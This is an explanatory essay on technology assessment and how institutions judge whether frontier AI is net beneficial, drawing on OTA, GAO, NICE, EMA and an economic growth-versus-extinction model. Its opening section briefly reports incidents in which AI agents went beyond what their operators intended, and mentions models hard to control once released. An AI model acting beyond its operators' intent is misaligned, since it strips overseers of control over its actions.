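# Judging whether frontier AI is net beneficial: lessons from institutional technology assessment

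## What technology assessment is and what a judgement of net benefit involves

Technology assessment is the organised study, for public decision makers, of a technology's likely good and bad effects and the choices it raises. The United States Congress created an office for it in 1972, and other parliaments and governments have since set up their own. They now face the question of whether the development of frontier AI is, on balance, good for the public, and who could credibly say so. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

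British politicians discussed both the benefits and the dangers of AI in late 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, in September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), described both hopes of economic growth and medical breakthroughs and a run of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened with a chapter called "The prize and the peril". It put the prize at up to £38 billion of extra output a year, based on OECD estimates of what AI could do for British productivity over a decade. The dangers it described, such as hostile actors' interest in biological weapons and models that are hard to control once released, are not expressed in money. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable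 harm, and held that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

In the United States, the same question has reached a court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sued five leading AI developers. Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Congress has so far not regulated the technology.

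Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' views on AI and found more negative than positive answers in every one, though the margin varied with the wording. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Pew's survey offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. These surveys measure what people expect from AI, and technology assessment exists to study whether those expectations are right.

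### Where the practice came from

Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, chaired a House subcommittee that reported in 1966 that Congress would benefit from an early warning system for developments in technology. On 7 March 1967 he introduced a bill for a technology assessment board. The bill failed, but Congress's disputes with the executive branch over a supersonic airliner and anti-ballistic missiles sustained interest in the idea. *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers* (Kellman, 1974) explained that opponents of such programmes tried to forecast the consequences, while supporters generally had better access to experts, and members of Congress had to judge between them without expertise of their own.

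*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give the US Congress early indications of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts of the applications of technology". The office was also to compare the impacts of alternative methods and programmes. Congress meant to use the findings as "one factor" in its own deliberations, and did not ask the office to subtract the adverse impacts from the beneficial ones.

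People disagreed from the start about what technology assessment was. There is still no single authoritative definition, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the Congressional Research Service's history of the agency. The National Academy of Sciences observed in 1969 that environmentalists took the term to mean a study of effects on natural resources, while budget analysts took it to mean better evaluation of public programmes. Some business-minded critics suspected it meant "technology arrestment". The National Academy of Engineering began with a similar worry but dropped it after running trial assessments with nearly 50 participants.

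No assessment can count every effect of a technology. In 1970 an academic witness told Daddario's subcommittee that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible", because human societies are so interconnected that nobody can trace a technology's direct and indirect effects even in hindsight. He argued that Congress should instead let the market direct technology, since it had on the whole worked very well. But to judge that the market had worked well, he had to appraise the effects of many technologies, which he had just said was impossible.

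Daddario had claimed less than that. He wrote in 1967 that assessment is "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment". He also listed questions that a definition would have to answer, including what an assessment would try to measure, over what timeframe and with what yardsticks.

### Five choices behind any claim of net benefit

The net benefit of an action is its benefits minus its harms, compared with an alternative. A claim about net benefit needs five things: the unit of assessment (a whole technology, one model, one use or one policy), the baseline (what would happen without the action), the people counted, the period, and a rule for combining unlike effects. Without all five, the claim that frontier AI is net beneficial is neither true nor false.

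This example uses an imaginary AI system and invented figures. Drug companies use the system to find medicines sooner, and over 20 years patients gain 50,000 extra years of healthy life, all after year eight because trials take time. Other firms use it for office work, and within five years 20,000 people lose their jobs. The average loss per job is $150,000 after subtracting what employers save. If a year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, the gain is $5 billion, the loss is $3 billion, and the net benefit is $2 billion. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the other four the same.

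| Choice | Original setting | New setting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The whole system | Its office use alone | −$3 billion |
| Baseline | No such system | A narrower system, for drug discovery only, that yields 40,000 healthy years and costs no jobs | −$2 billion |
| People | Everyone affected | Residents of the home country, who receive 20,000 of the healthy years and bear all the job losses | −$1 billion |
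| Period | 20 years | 5 years | −$3 billion |
| Rule | $100,000 per healthy year | $50,000 per healthy year | −$0.5 billion |

The unit of assessment often depends on what prompted the study. Kellman distinguished assessments that start from a problem, which tend to find near-term harms, from those that start from a technology and follow both its good and bad effects. He preferred a third kind, which starts from a public goal and compares ways of reaching it. A labour ministry alarmed by redundancies would study the use of the imaginary system in offices, while a health ministry that wanted new medicines would compare the system with other ways of getting them. Assessments have usually started from a problem. A speaker at the American Bar Association in 1975, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, cited a survey with ten problem-initiated assessments for every technology-initiated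 one. The unit is harder to choose for general-purpose models, because a single use is small enough to study but leaves out the others, and nobody can list all the uses of a whole model in advance.

Baselines are easier to overlook, because people tend to compare a new technology with the world as it was before. The 1972 Act's instruction to examine alternative methods guards against this, and the narrower drug-discovery system in the table is one such alternative. The baseline also depends on what competitors would do. If a rival would release an equally capable system a month later, one company's decision to release is responsible for only about a month's worth of the cures and lay-offs. Much of the argument over the American lawsuit is about how competitors would respond. The value of an order that stopped five companies would depend on whether developers elsewhere also slowed down. President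 Trump's case for rapid development, which is based on staying ahead of China, assumes that they would carry on.

Assessors have to decide whose benefits and harms to count. Daddario expected Congress's assessments to deal mostly with applications inside the United States, though he added that the entire world was the system of concern. A national legislature has an obvious reason to put its own citizens first. But a few firms in two countries build frontier AI and the rest of the world uses it, so focusing on one country's citizens can make the technology look more or less beneficial than it is.

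He also wanted the emphasis on short-term effects that natural science could measure. This makes findings firmer, but in the imaginary case it leads to a "no", because the redundancies come years before the medicines. The same emphasis would make a technology look better than it is if its conveniences came first and its damage built up slowly.

More evidence cannot settle the combining rule. The drug-discovery system breaks even if a year of healthy life is valued at $60,000, and no experiment can show whether that value is too high or too low. Some rules set no exchange rate between health and money. One such rule requires that no group end up worse off without compensation. Under that rule, the system fails however many patients it saves, unless someone pays the displaced workers their $3 billion. Daddario proposed using present human values as the frame of reference, but that helps only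 where people share those values.

Some of the current disagreement over frontier AI looks less like a contradiction once the five choices are considered. The British productivity figure covers the use of AI across one economy over ten years, in pounds. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs are concerned with new frontier models and with harms as severe as human extinction. A person could accept both accounts and still need a baseline and a combining rule to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

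### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Even a fully specified question may have no knowable answer. Under risk, an assessor can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability based on a solid record. Under uncertainty, the assessor can list the outcomes, but their probabilities are in dispute. Under ignorance, the list is incomplete. "Deep uncertainty" covers both uncertainty and ignorance.

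This difference affects what an assessor can calculate. Suppose the imaginary system is certain to cause the job losses but may fail to find any useful drugs. If a long record of similar programmes put the chance of success at 0.8, the expected result would be 0.8 × $5 billion − $3 billion, a gain of $1 billion. If specialists' estimates of that chance ran from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected result would range from a loss of $1 billion to a gain of $1 billion. The assessor could then honestly report only that whether to expect a gain or a loss depends on whether the chance exceeds 0.6. If the system might also have effects that nobody has thought of, the assessor could not include them in the calculation.

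Frontier AI involves all three conditions. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, noted continuing disagreement over both what the risks are and how likely they are. Some of the numbers in circulation look like risk but are not. For example, the plaintiffs in California cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". This is stated as a probability, but it is not based on a series of past cases, as the failure rate of a type of drug is. It may still be useful as one informed person's judgement.

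### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better knowledge makes a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

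Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but change was difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a technology's effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build social and economic life around it. That same process makes the technology hard to change. Collingridge called the result entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

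Since Collingridge thought prediction hopeless in a technology's early years, he advised decision makers to keep their options open and prefer choices that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and undone cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a gap in this advice. Making a choice easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy denied that ignorance is ever this complete for most technologies. Forecasts for the electric car in 1990, for example, could draw on eighty years of experience with petrol cars, and some ability to predict makes it possible to judge where flexibility is worth paying for. This seems right, and it means that assessment is still useful and that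 the quality of early forecasts matters a good deal.

Frontier AI worsens both halves of the dilemma. Narayan told Parliament that, in tests by the government's AI Security Institute, the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. At the five-month rate, an assessment that took a year would describe models whose successors could handle tasks about five times as long. Correction can become impossible in a day, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), others can copy them and nobody can recall them.

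Since the 1970s, public institutions have taken five approaches to judging under these conditions. OTA's analysts set out policy options with their likely consequences and left the judgement to elected members. Economists in regulatory agencies and health services convert benefits and harms into a common unit, such as money or years of healthy life, and add them up. Lawmakers who adopt the precautionary principle give special weight to serious or irreversible harm and act against it without waiting for full proof. Organisers of participatory assessments bring together lay citizens or affected groups, give them evidence and time to deliberate, and ask them to weigh the benefits and harms. International scientific panels summarise what researchers know and how confident they are in it, and leave governments to weigh the benefits and harms.

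## Setting out options without a verdict: the Office of Technology Assessment

OTA's analysts set out the options, and elected members judged them. Part of the case for this division of work is democratic. Evidence cannot settle how many jobs a life is worth, and an engineer has no more authority on that question than anyone else. Voters can also remove a legislator, but not an analyst, who weighs such things badly. When OTA (1993) audited its own reports, one congressional aide said the office should never recommend a course of action because, unlike Congress, it was accountable for its pronouncements only indirectly, through the members on its board.

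A verdict on a whole technology would also be of limited use to a legislature. Congress can fund research, set a safety standard or change the rules on liability, but it does not vote on whether AI is good. If analysts proved that AI was net beneficial, a member would still not know whether to require tests before a model's release, because the proof would compare AI with no AI rather than with AI that developers must test. The imaginary drug-discovery system in the previous section was worth $2 billion more than having no system, but $2 billion less than a narrower system that eliminated no jobs. Legislators who heard only the first figure could approve the worse of the two systems. Comparing the options side by side prevents this mistake, provided the better option is among them.

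Members of Congress with opposed interests can also accept the same study if it contains no verdict. In *Technology Assessment*, Blair (1994), an assistant director of OTA, described a member of the office's board who voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options. Blair thought the member had done both his jobs, first confirming that the staff had carried out the study properly and then speaking for his constituents, though some people thought this hypocritical.

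### How OTA made an assessment

An assessment usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, and most requests were made jointly with the committee's senior member from the other party. The board and the director could also propose studies, according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*. Staff checked whether OTA had the resources, whether it could provide the information, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The office often had many more requests than it could take on, so its directors consulted other committees and board members before setting priorities. They also put a good deal of effort into defining the scope. The director then submitted a proposal to the board, which had equal numbers from each party. The board decided whether to go ahead and approved the budget.

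For each major study, OTA recruited an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome, seeking a wide range of views. The panel met two or three times. Its members suggested approaches, pointed staff to evidence and perspectives they had missed, and criticised drafts. OTA did not ask them to agree. Blair explained that if a consensus had been possible, Congress probably would not have asked for the study. Negotiating an agreed text would also have tended to remove the disputes that members of Congress needed to understand. OTA took sole responsibility for the content, so panellists could help without endorsing the conclusions.

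A project team, typically of two to six people, did the research, hired contractors for particular analyses, and held workshops with other experts and interested parties. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in OTA's panels and workshops. Drafts then went to outside reviewers, often as many as a hundred. Once the director had approved the final text, the board voted on its release. Members who disliked the findings could still vote for release, since the vote certified that the staff had considered all the relevant interests and put the draft through external review. OTA sent the report to the committee that had asked for it and a summary to every member of Congress, then released the report to the public.

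All this typically took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000 directly, plus indirect costs that were often substantial. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee that asked for a study at the start of one might receive it as the next began. The auditors found that several reports had still contributed to laws passed as much as five years after publication. OTA could also work faster. It finished a study of Moon and Mars exploration in about six months, with an experienced project director who already knew something of the subject.

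### OTA's audit of its own reports

In September 1992 OTA's director authorised five staff members to examine the policy analysis in the office's full reports. Programme managers nominated reports they considered good examples, and the team read 18 of them, two from each of OTA's nine programmes. One team member interviewed each report's project director, and two members read the report. They then scored it on a range of features, mostly on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

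The team also collected outside opinions. Four former congressional aides each evaluated three reports, using their own criteria. The team interviewed 13 current aides by telephone and commissioned essays from five former project directors. It also spoke to 12 recent first-time project directors and invited ten outside experts to a one-day workshop.

Nearly everyone praised OTA, and some called it the best policy office of its kind. The auditors' scores were more mixed. They found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports, though their statistical chapter gives the figure as one-third. Most lapses were minor, but one report was so one-sided, or so short of supporting evidence, that a reader could have accused it of outright advocacy. In a few others, the staff left a controversial premise undefended, for instance by explaining how to carry out a policy without giving any reason to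 think it was worthwhile. Nobody accused OTA of favouring Democrats or Republicans.

These judgements of objectivity were unreliable. The auditors and the former congressional aides had ten reports in common, and each group found lapses in five of them. They agreed that two reports had lapses and that two did not, but disagreed about the other six. If each group had picked five reports at random, they would have agreed on about five of the ten, so agreement on four is no better than chance. Ten reports are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that OTA had no shared test of objectivity, the quality it valued most. One of its programme managers told the auditors that the meaning of objectivity had changed over time and differed between programmes, and that the office needed to think it through.

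Seven of the 18 reports contained explicit or implicit recommendations. The 1972 Act does not prohibit recommendations, and the auditors could find no rule against them from the board or any director. But many of the auditors' colleagues believed that the Act did prohibit them, so the finding surprised the auditors. In three of the seven reports, the auditors judged that data and analysis supported the advice well. In the other four, the staff had shown a preference without justifying it or had left out reasonable alternatives. A former aide complained that one report's options were really "recommendations hidden under another name".

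The most serious finding for this approach was that reports often analysed their options poorly. About eight of the reports had little or no analysis of what their options would achieve or cost, or what side effects they might have. Only nine compared their options with one another. Options filled about 15% of the average report's pages, although 11 reports offered between six and 20 options and another five offered more than 20. Almost all the current and former aides agreed that OTA should not present options it had not analysed.

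The auditors asked project directors how they had developed their options. About half mentioned "brainstorming" by the staff, and about half mentioned the project director "sitting and thinking". The question was open-ended, and the auditors acknowledged that offering a list of methods might have produced different answers. Even so, OTA had elaborate procedures for gathering evidence about a problem and much looser ones for working out what Congress could do about it. Project directors confirmed they had spent more time and money on the problem than on the options.

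Only three reports included an option that would reduce the federal government's role, and a workshop participant criticised OTA for typically favouring federal intervention over markets or state and local government. The auditors replied that an adviser to Congress will naturally concentrate on what Congress can do. They still urged project directors to mention the alternatives, because leaving them out could look like ideological bias.

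They proposed several remedies to OTA's management, including a standing panel of senior staff to advise the director when colleagues disagreed about a report's objectivity, and guides to the evidence on options that OTA often offered, such as more money for research. Since managers had chosen the 18 reports as good examples, the weaknesses were probably more common in OTA's work as a whole.

### Starting from a problem or from a technology

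The auditors also divided the reports by their starting point. Thirteen were "problem-driven", such as a study of how to improve cars' fuel economy. Five were "technology-driven" and examined the implications of a technology, such as human genome sequencing. The problem-driven reports scored higher for both their account of the problem and the options they set out.

| Average score (1 to 5) | 13 problem-driven reports | 5 technology-driven reports | All 18 |
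|---|---|---|---|
| Context, findings and issues | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Goals and options | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Five reports are a weak basis for a general rule. If one of them had scored two points higher on its options, the average for technology-driven reports would have risen by 0.4, more than half the gap. The auditors doubted that the difference was meaningful and suggested that analysts may find current problems easier to handle than future ones.

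If there is a real difference, it matters for a body asked about "AI" as a whole, which would be starting from an exceptionally broad technology. But *Critical Connections*, one of the three reports the auditors praised most, was technology-driven and about as broad. It covered the effect of new communications technologies on American society. Its staff first examined opportunities and obstacles in business, politics, culture and individuals' personal lives. They then identified five policy issues, including fair access to communications and the security of the network, and wrote a chapter on each, with about ten options ranging from very little federal action to a good deal more. The study took about three years.

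A body assessing AI could do the same by turning the subject into a set of decisions. For example, it could study whether to require outside tests before a model's release, or who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. Evidence can change votes on these questions, and current law provides a natural baseline for each. But separate studies can miss effects that build up across them. A study of AI in call centres and another of AI in law firms might each find that displaced workers could move to other office jobs, and both would be wrong if AI were taking over those jobs as well. *Critical Connections* reduced this risk by giving an overview of the whole communications system before its chapters on particular issues.

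An assessment office that prefers to study existing problems can also report too late. The 1972 Act asked for early indications of a technology's effects. By 1994, as Blair described it, the office had taken on a broader and more problem-oriented role, and congressional committees determined almost all of its work. A participant in the auditors' workshop urged OTA's leaders to resist Congress's appetite for short-term studies, arguing that OTA was the only place in the federal government that could think about longer-term issues, especially where hasty action might cause irreversible changes in society. The auditors' scores are not evidence for or against this argument, because the auditors rated the quality of the analysis and deliberately left out a report's influence. If Collingridge was right that a technology is easiest to control while it is young, an early report may do more good than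 a late one even if its analysis is much weaker.

Even a report on frontier AI published on time could describe models that newer ones had long since surpassed. Its policy options might become outdated more slowly than its description of the technology, since a comparison of ways to assign liability, for example, does not depend on which model is newest.

### The Government Accountability Office on AI

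The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, began making technology assessments in 2002 and now applies much of OTA's approach to AI. GAO makes recommendations in its ordinary audits, but the policy options in its technology assessments "do not endorse a particular course of action", according to its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). Teams are to choose a policy objective that is not biased towards any option. They can analyse the options on several dimensions, such as cost, effects on different groups and possible unintended consequences. They present each option's opportunities and drawbacks without combining the results into an overall ranking.

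GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assessed the environmental and human effects of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. EPTA, a network of parliamentary assessment offices, lists the project in *Artificial Intelligence* as running from November 2023 to April 2025. Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters had asked for a study of generative AI's potential harms and how to mitigate them, according to Markey's office in *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025).

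GAO described the benefits in general terms, such as dramatically higher productivity, and gave more detail about the harms. It discussed energy and water use and highlighted five risks to people and society, including unsafe systems that give false information or help malicious users. However, it had little data to measure these harms. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres accounted for about 4% of American electricity demand in 2022 and could reach 6% in 2026, but GAO could not tell how much of this came from generative AI. Companies generally did not report their energy and water use, and they kept some key technical information private. GAO concluded that both benefits and risks were "unknown or unclear", and it did not weigh one against the other.

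It then offered three options for each kind of effect. For environmental effects, policymakers could keep current policy, improve data collection, or encourage more efficient technology. For human effects, they could keep current policy, encourage the use of existing frameworks for managing AI risks, or share best practices and set standards. GAO's summary describes the advantages and drawbacks of each option but doesn't estimate their size. For example, if developers reported more about their energy and water use, policymakers could identify which effects to address, but companies might regard the information as proprietary. Markey commented on the finished report that "while there are many benefits, there are also many costs", a conclusion that did not depend on the report's findings.

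GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) covered a narrower subject, in which the same abilities serve attackers and defenders. GAO described how AI improves fraudulent messages and makes attacks faster and more precise, citing a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. Defenders use AI to find flaws in source code and search large amounts of network data quickly. GAO set out the two sides separately, and its main findings contain no judgement about which side gains more. Such a judgement would be hard to support, since GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's offensive or defensive capabilities.

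The options were more definite than in 2025. GAO listed 16 of them under four policy goals and called them a "menu of alternatives". One would require a person to authorise consequential actions that an AI system initiates in cybersecurity. Another would restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone had certified it. This fits the idea that narrower questions produce more usable options, although two reports cannot establish it. The narrower scope also limited what the options covered. They deal mainly with how organisations defend themselves and use AI to do so, and none addresses whether a developer should release a model that would help attackers. The report contains facts relevant to whether such a release would be net beneficial, but it does not compare releasing the model with holding it back.

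### Hidden values and missing answers

Analysts who decline to give a verdict still make value choices. An expert at OTA's workshop pointed out that these choices enter at every step, in the selection of methods, data and options. The choice of options may matter most, because a legislator can easily overlook an option that is missing from the list. OTA's reports seldom included an option for less federal involvement. GAO's 2025 options on generative AI leaned the other way, towards encouragement and voluntary standards. None would require developers to disclose anything or stop them from releasing a model, so the list omits the policy sought by the groups now suing to freeze new models. A list of options can therefore look neutral when it is not, whereas an explicit verdict at least makes clear that the analysts have taken a position.

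OTA's auditors thought that analysts could not avoid value choices altogether. They advised project directors to be explicit about the choices they made, and they admired *Critical Connections* for doing this. Its staff stated that Congress could not fully achieve all five policy goals at once and would have to trade some against others, such as a more secure network against wider access. They also showed which options fitted each of three views of what communication is for: a good to buy and sell, a source of economic growth, or a service on which all of society depends. Readers who disagreed with the staff's values could still use the analysis to see which policies followed from their own.

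The complaint that this approach leaves the public without a judgement is harder to answer. The approach assumes that elected members will weigh the options once the analysts have finished. If they do nothing, the current policy continues, whether or not anyone has shown that it is the best one. GAO reduces this problem a little by listing the status quo as an option with its own drawbacks. But a citizen still cannot learn from a list of options whether frontier AI is doing more good than harm.

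Assessors can go further than GAO did without taking over the politicians' role. Many of the aides who spoke to OTA's auditors thought that when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one way of reaching a stated goal, the office might have a duty to tell Congress so. Congress would still choose the goal. Assessors can also report when one option is worse than another on every count, since no reasonable set of values would favour it. Where the options involve a trade-off, they can state what a person would have to believe to prefer each one. For the imaginary drug-discovery system, they could report the break-even value of $60,000 for a year of healthy life. The public would then have a definite answer, conditional on a value that voters and legislators can debate. Calculating the break-even value requires estimates of the healthy years gained and the jobs lost, and GAO did not have comparable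 figures for generative AI.

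## Adding up benefits and harms in a common unit

With a break-even value, legislators still have to decide whether a year of healthy life is worth $60,000. Economists in regulatory agencies and health services instead set such prices in advance and apply them to every decision. They argue that governments put a price on life anyway, because an agency that refuses to spend $3 million to prevent one death has implicitly valued that life at less than $3 million.

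Hidden prices also tend to be inconsistent. Suppose a transport ministry rejects safety measures that cost $2 million per death prevented, while an environment ministry pays $50 million per death prevented. Moving $50 million from the second ministry to the first would cause one more death and prevent 25. Believing that life is priceless does not justify letting 24 more people die. If both ministries had to use the same published price, the gap would be obvious, and voters could debate the price. A published price also makes it harder for analysts to slip their own preferences into a study, as OTA's staff sometimes did.

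### Cost-benefit analysis

In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists the effects of an action compared with a baseline, estimates the size of each, converts them all into money and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Market prices are a starting point for things people buy. For risks of death, economists look at what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, or how much more they want to be paid for a dangerous job. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

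Analysts usually give less weight to effects that come later. At a discount rate r, an amount that arrives in t years is divided by (1 + r)^t. The imaginary drug-discovery system from the first section produced $5 billion of health gains and $3 billion of job losses. Suppose all the gains arrive in year 14 and all the losses in year 3. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% then changes the system's net benefit of about $0.56 billion to a net loss of about $0.07 billion.

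A positive total means that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, though they may not actually pay that compensation.

### Health technology assessment

Health services routinely make this kind of calculation. In health technology assessment, analysts compare a medicine, device or procedure with current care, often by its cost per unit of health gained. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year in poorer health as less, so two extra years at a quality of 0.7 add 1.4 QALYs.

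Analysts then calculate the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of the new treatment divided by the extra QALYs. A treatment that costs £12,000 more than current care and adds 0.5 QALYs has a ratio of £24,000 per QALY. The health service judges whether that is good value by comparing it with a threshold, the most it will normally pay for one QALY. The net monetary benefit is the threshold multiplied by the extra QALYs, minus the extra cost. At a threshold of £30,000, the treatment has a net benefit of £15,000 − £12,000, or £3,000. At £20,000 it has a net loss of £2,000, so the manufacturer would have to offer a discount of £2,000 for the treatment to break even.

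Those two thresholds were the ends of the range that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used until April 2026. NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. The example treatment has a positive net benefit at both ends of the new range.

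Independent committees weigh the threshold alongside other considerations when they make recommendations, and NICE's manual sets no precise maximum. Below £25,000 per QALY, a committee normally relies on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Above it, members must also consider how certain the estimate is, any benefits it leaves out and any effects on health inequalities. Above £35,000, they need an increasingly strong case. *NICE's new methods*, an article about the institute's 2022 revision of its rules, notes that committees have been willing to exceed the usual range. They can also be stricter. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) found that committees had used a threshold at the lower end of the old range or below it in 56% of the recent appraisals it reviewed. The ABPI is the drug industry's trade association and has an interest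 in higher thresholds.

Committees can also give extra weight to patients with severe conditions by multiplying their QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. Suppose a treatment for a very severe disease costs £12,000 more and adds 0.3 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, the NHS could have spent the £12,000 to gain 0.48 QALYs for other patients, so funding the treatment loses 0.18 QALYs overall. With the 1.7 weighting, the gain counts as 0.51 QALYs, which is more than 0.48, so the treatment passes. The manual requires committees to see the result both with and without the weighting, so if they choose to help the sickest patients, they know how much health other patients lose.

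The threshold is partly a political choice. According to the manual, the right maximum depends on how much health other patients lose when the NHS pays for a new treatment, but NICE lacks the information to calculate it precisely. Ministers decided on the 2026 increase, the first formal one since NICE was created in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. A trade deal does not change how much health the NHS gets from its other spending. If hospitals could gain a QALY for £15,000 elsewhere, the £12,000 treatment would add 0.5 QALYs but displace 0.8. NICE defended the government's role, arguing that elected politicians should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. The public can at least see the threshold and hold ministers responsible for it.

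### Medicines regulators' tables and weighted scores

Medicines regulators also weigh benefits against harms, usually without a common unit. According to the European Medicines Agency, European law requires regulators to refuse a medicine if its balance of benefits and risks is unfavourable. In the United States, FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the decision as an "informed judgment" that depends on the case. Officials consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how good the evidence is and whether they can manage the risks. They may approve a dangerous drug for a fatal illness but not for healthy people. For opioids and other controlled drugs, they also count harm to people who misuse drugs prescribed to someone else.

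The European agency summarises the main effects of a medicine in a table. Kouroumalis (2017), in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*, reproduced the first one it published, for the thyroid cancer drug lenvatinib. These are some of its rows:

| Effect | Placebo (131 patients) | Lenvatinib (261 patients) | Assessors' comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died | 3.6 months | 18.3 months | Consistent and significant effect |
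| Median survival | Not estimable | Not estimable | Patients switching treatment confounded the comparison |
| Severe high blood pressure | 3.8% | 42.9% | Further data support the link |
| Deaths related to treatment | 0% | 2.3% | Low numbers |

The table shows that the drug delayed the disease by more than a year, that nobody had shown it to prolong life, and that it probably killed a few patients. It does not combine these effects into a total. Doing so would require a view on how many months of delay would offset one death, and the assessors do not state one.

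A table without a total still depends on judgement. Assessors who tried the format complained that each could choose which effects to include. Kouroumalis also gave an example of double counting, in which the table for an arthritis drug listed patients in remission and patients with low disease activity as separate benefits, although everyone in the first group also belonged to the second. The comments on uncertainty vary too. *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment* (2025) examined the agency's reports on 64 cancer drug applications and found that assessors had described the 263 uncertainties in them without a consistent structure. Some descriptions gave the cause of the doubt, while others gave only its consequence or called for more data.

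Weighted scoring is a compromise between a table and a full conversion into money. Assessors score each option from 0 to 100 on each effect, give each effect a weight, and add up the weighted scores. Suppose a drug scores 80 for controlling a disease and 30 for safety, while a placebo scores 20 and 90. If disease control has 55% of the weight, the drug scores higher overall, 57.5 to 51.5. If that weight falls below 50%, the placebo scores higher. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) tested such models on five drugs with groups of four to six assessors, and each group finished a model in less than a day. The team thought full models would help most in difficult or contentious cases, and recommended showing how far each weight could move before the result changed. The agency adopted the simpler table as standard practice.

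### Growth against extinction

Health technology assessment could work for a single use of AI, such as reading scans. A NICE committee considers a technology only for the use it was asked about and normally compares it with established NHS practice. Frontier AI as a whole affects far more than health. Economists need a measure that covers both income and survival to judge these effects in a common unit.

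In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones used such a measure to ask when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He weighed faster growth against the chance that AI would kill everyone. In the 2023 working paper version, he first supposed that using AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that society chooses how many years to use it.

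The answer depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into welfare. Jones used a standard one, where c is consumption per person:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is not 1

γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Being dead has a welfare of zero, and the constant ū raises the welfare of being alive above that. Jones set ū to match how Americans value their lives today. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1, today's welfare is 6 whichever γ he uses.

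Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. When γ is 2, the utility function becomes 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises welfare from 6 to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

Another year of AI is worth having if the extra consumption is worth more than the expected loss of life. At the start, the gain is 10% of a year's consumption. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, and society should go ahead. But life becomes more valuable as people grow richer. When a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and society should stop.

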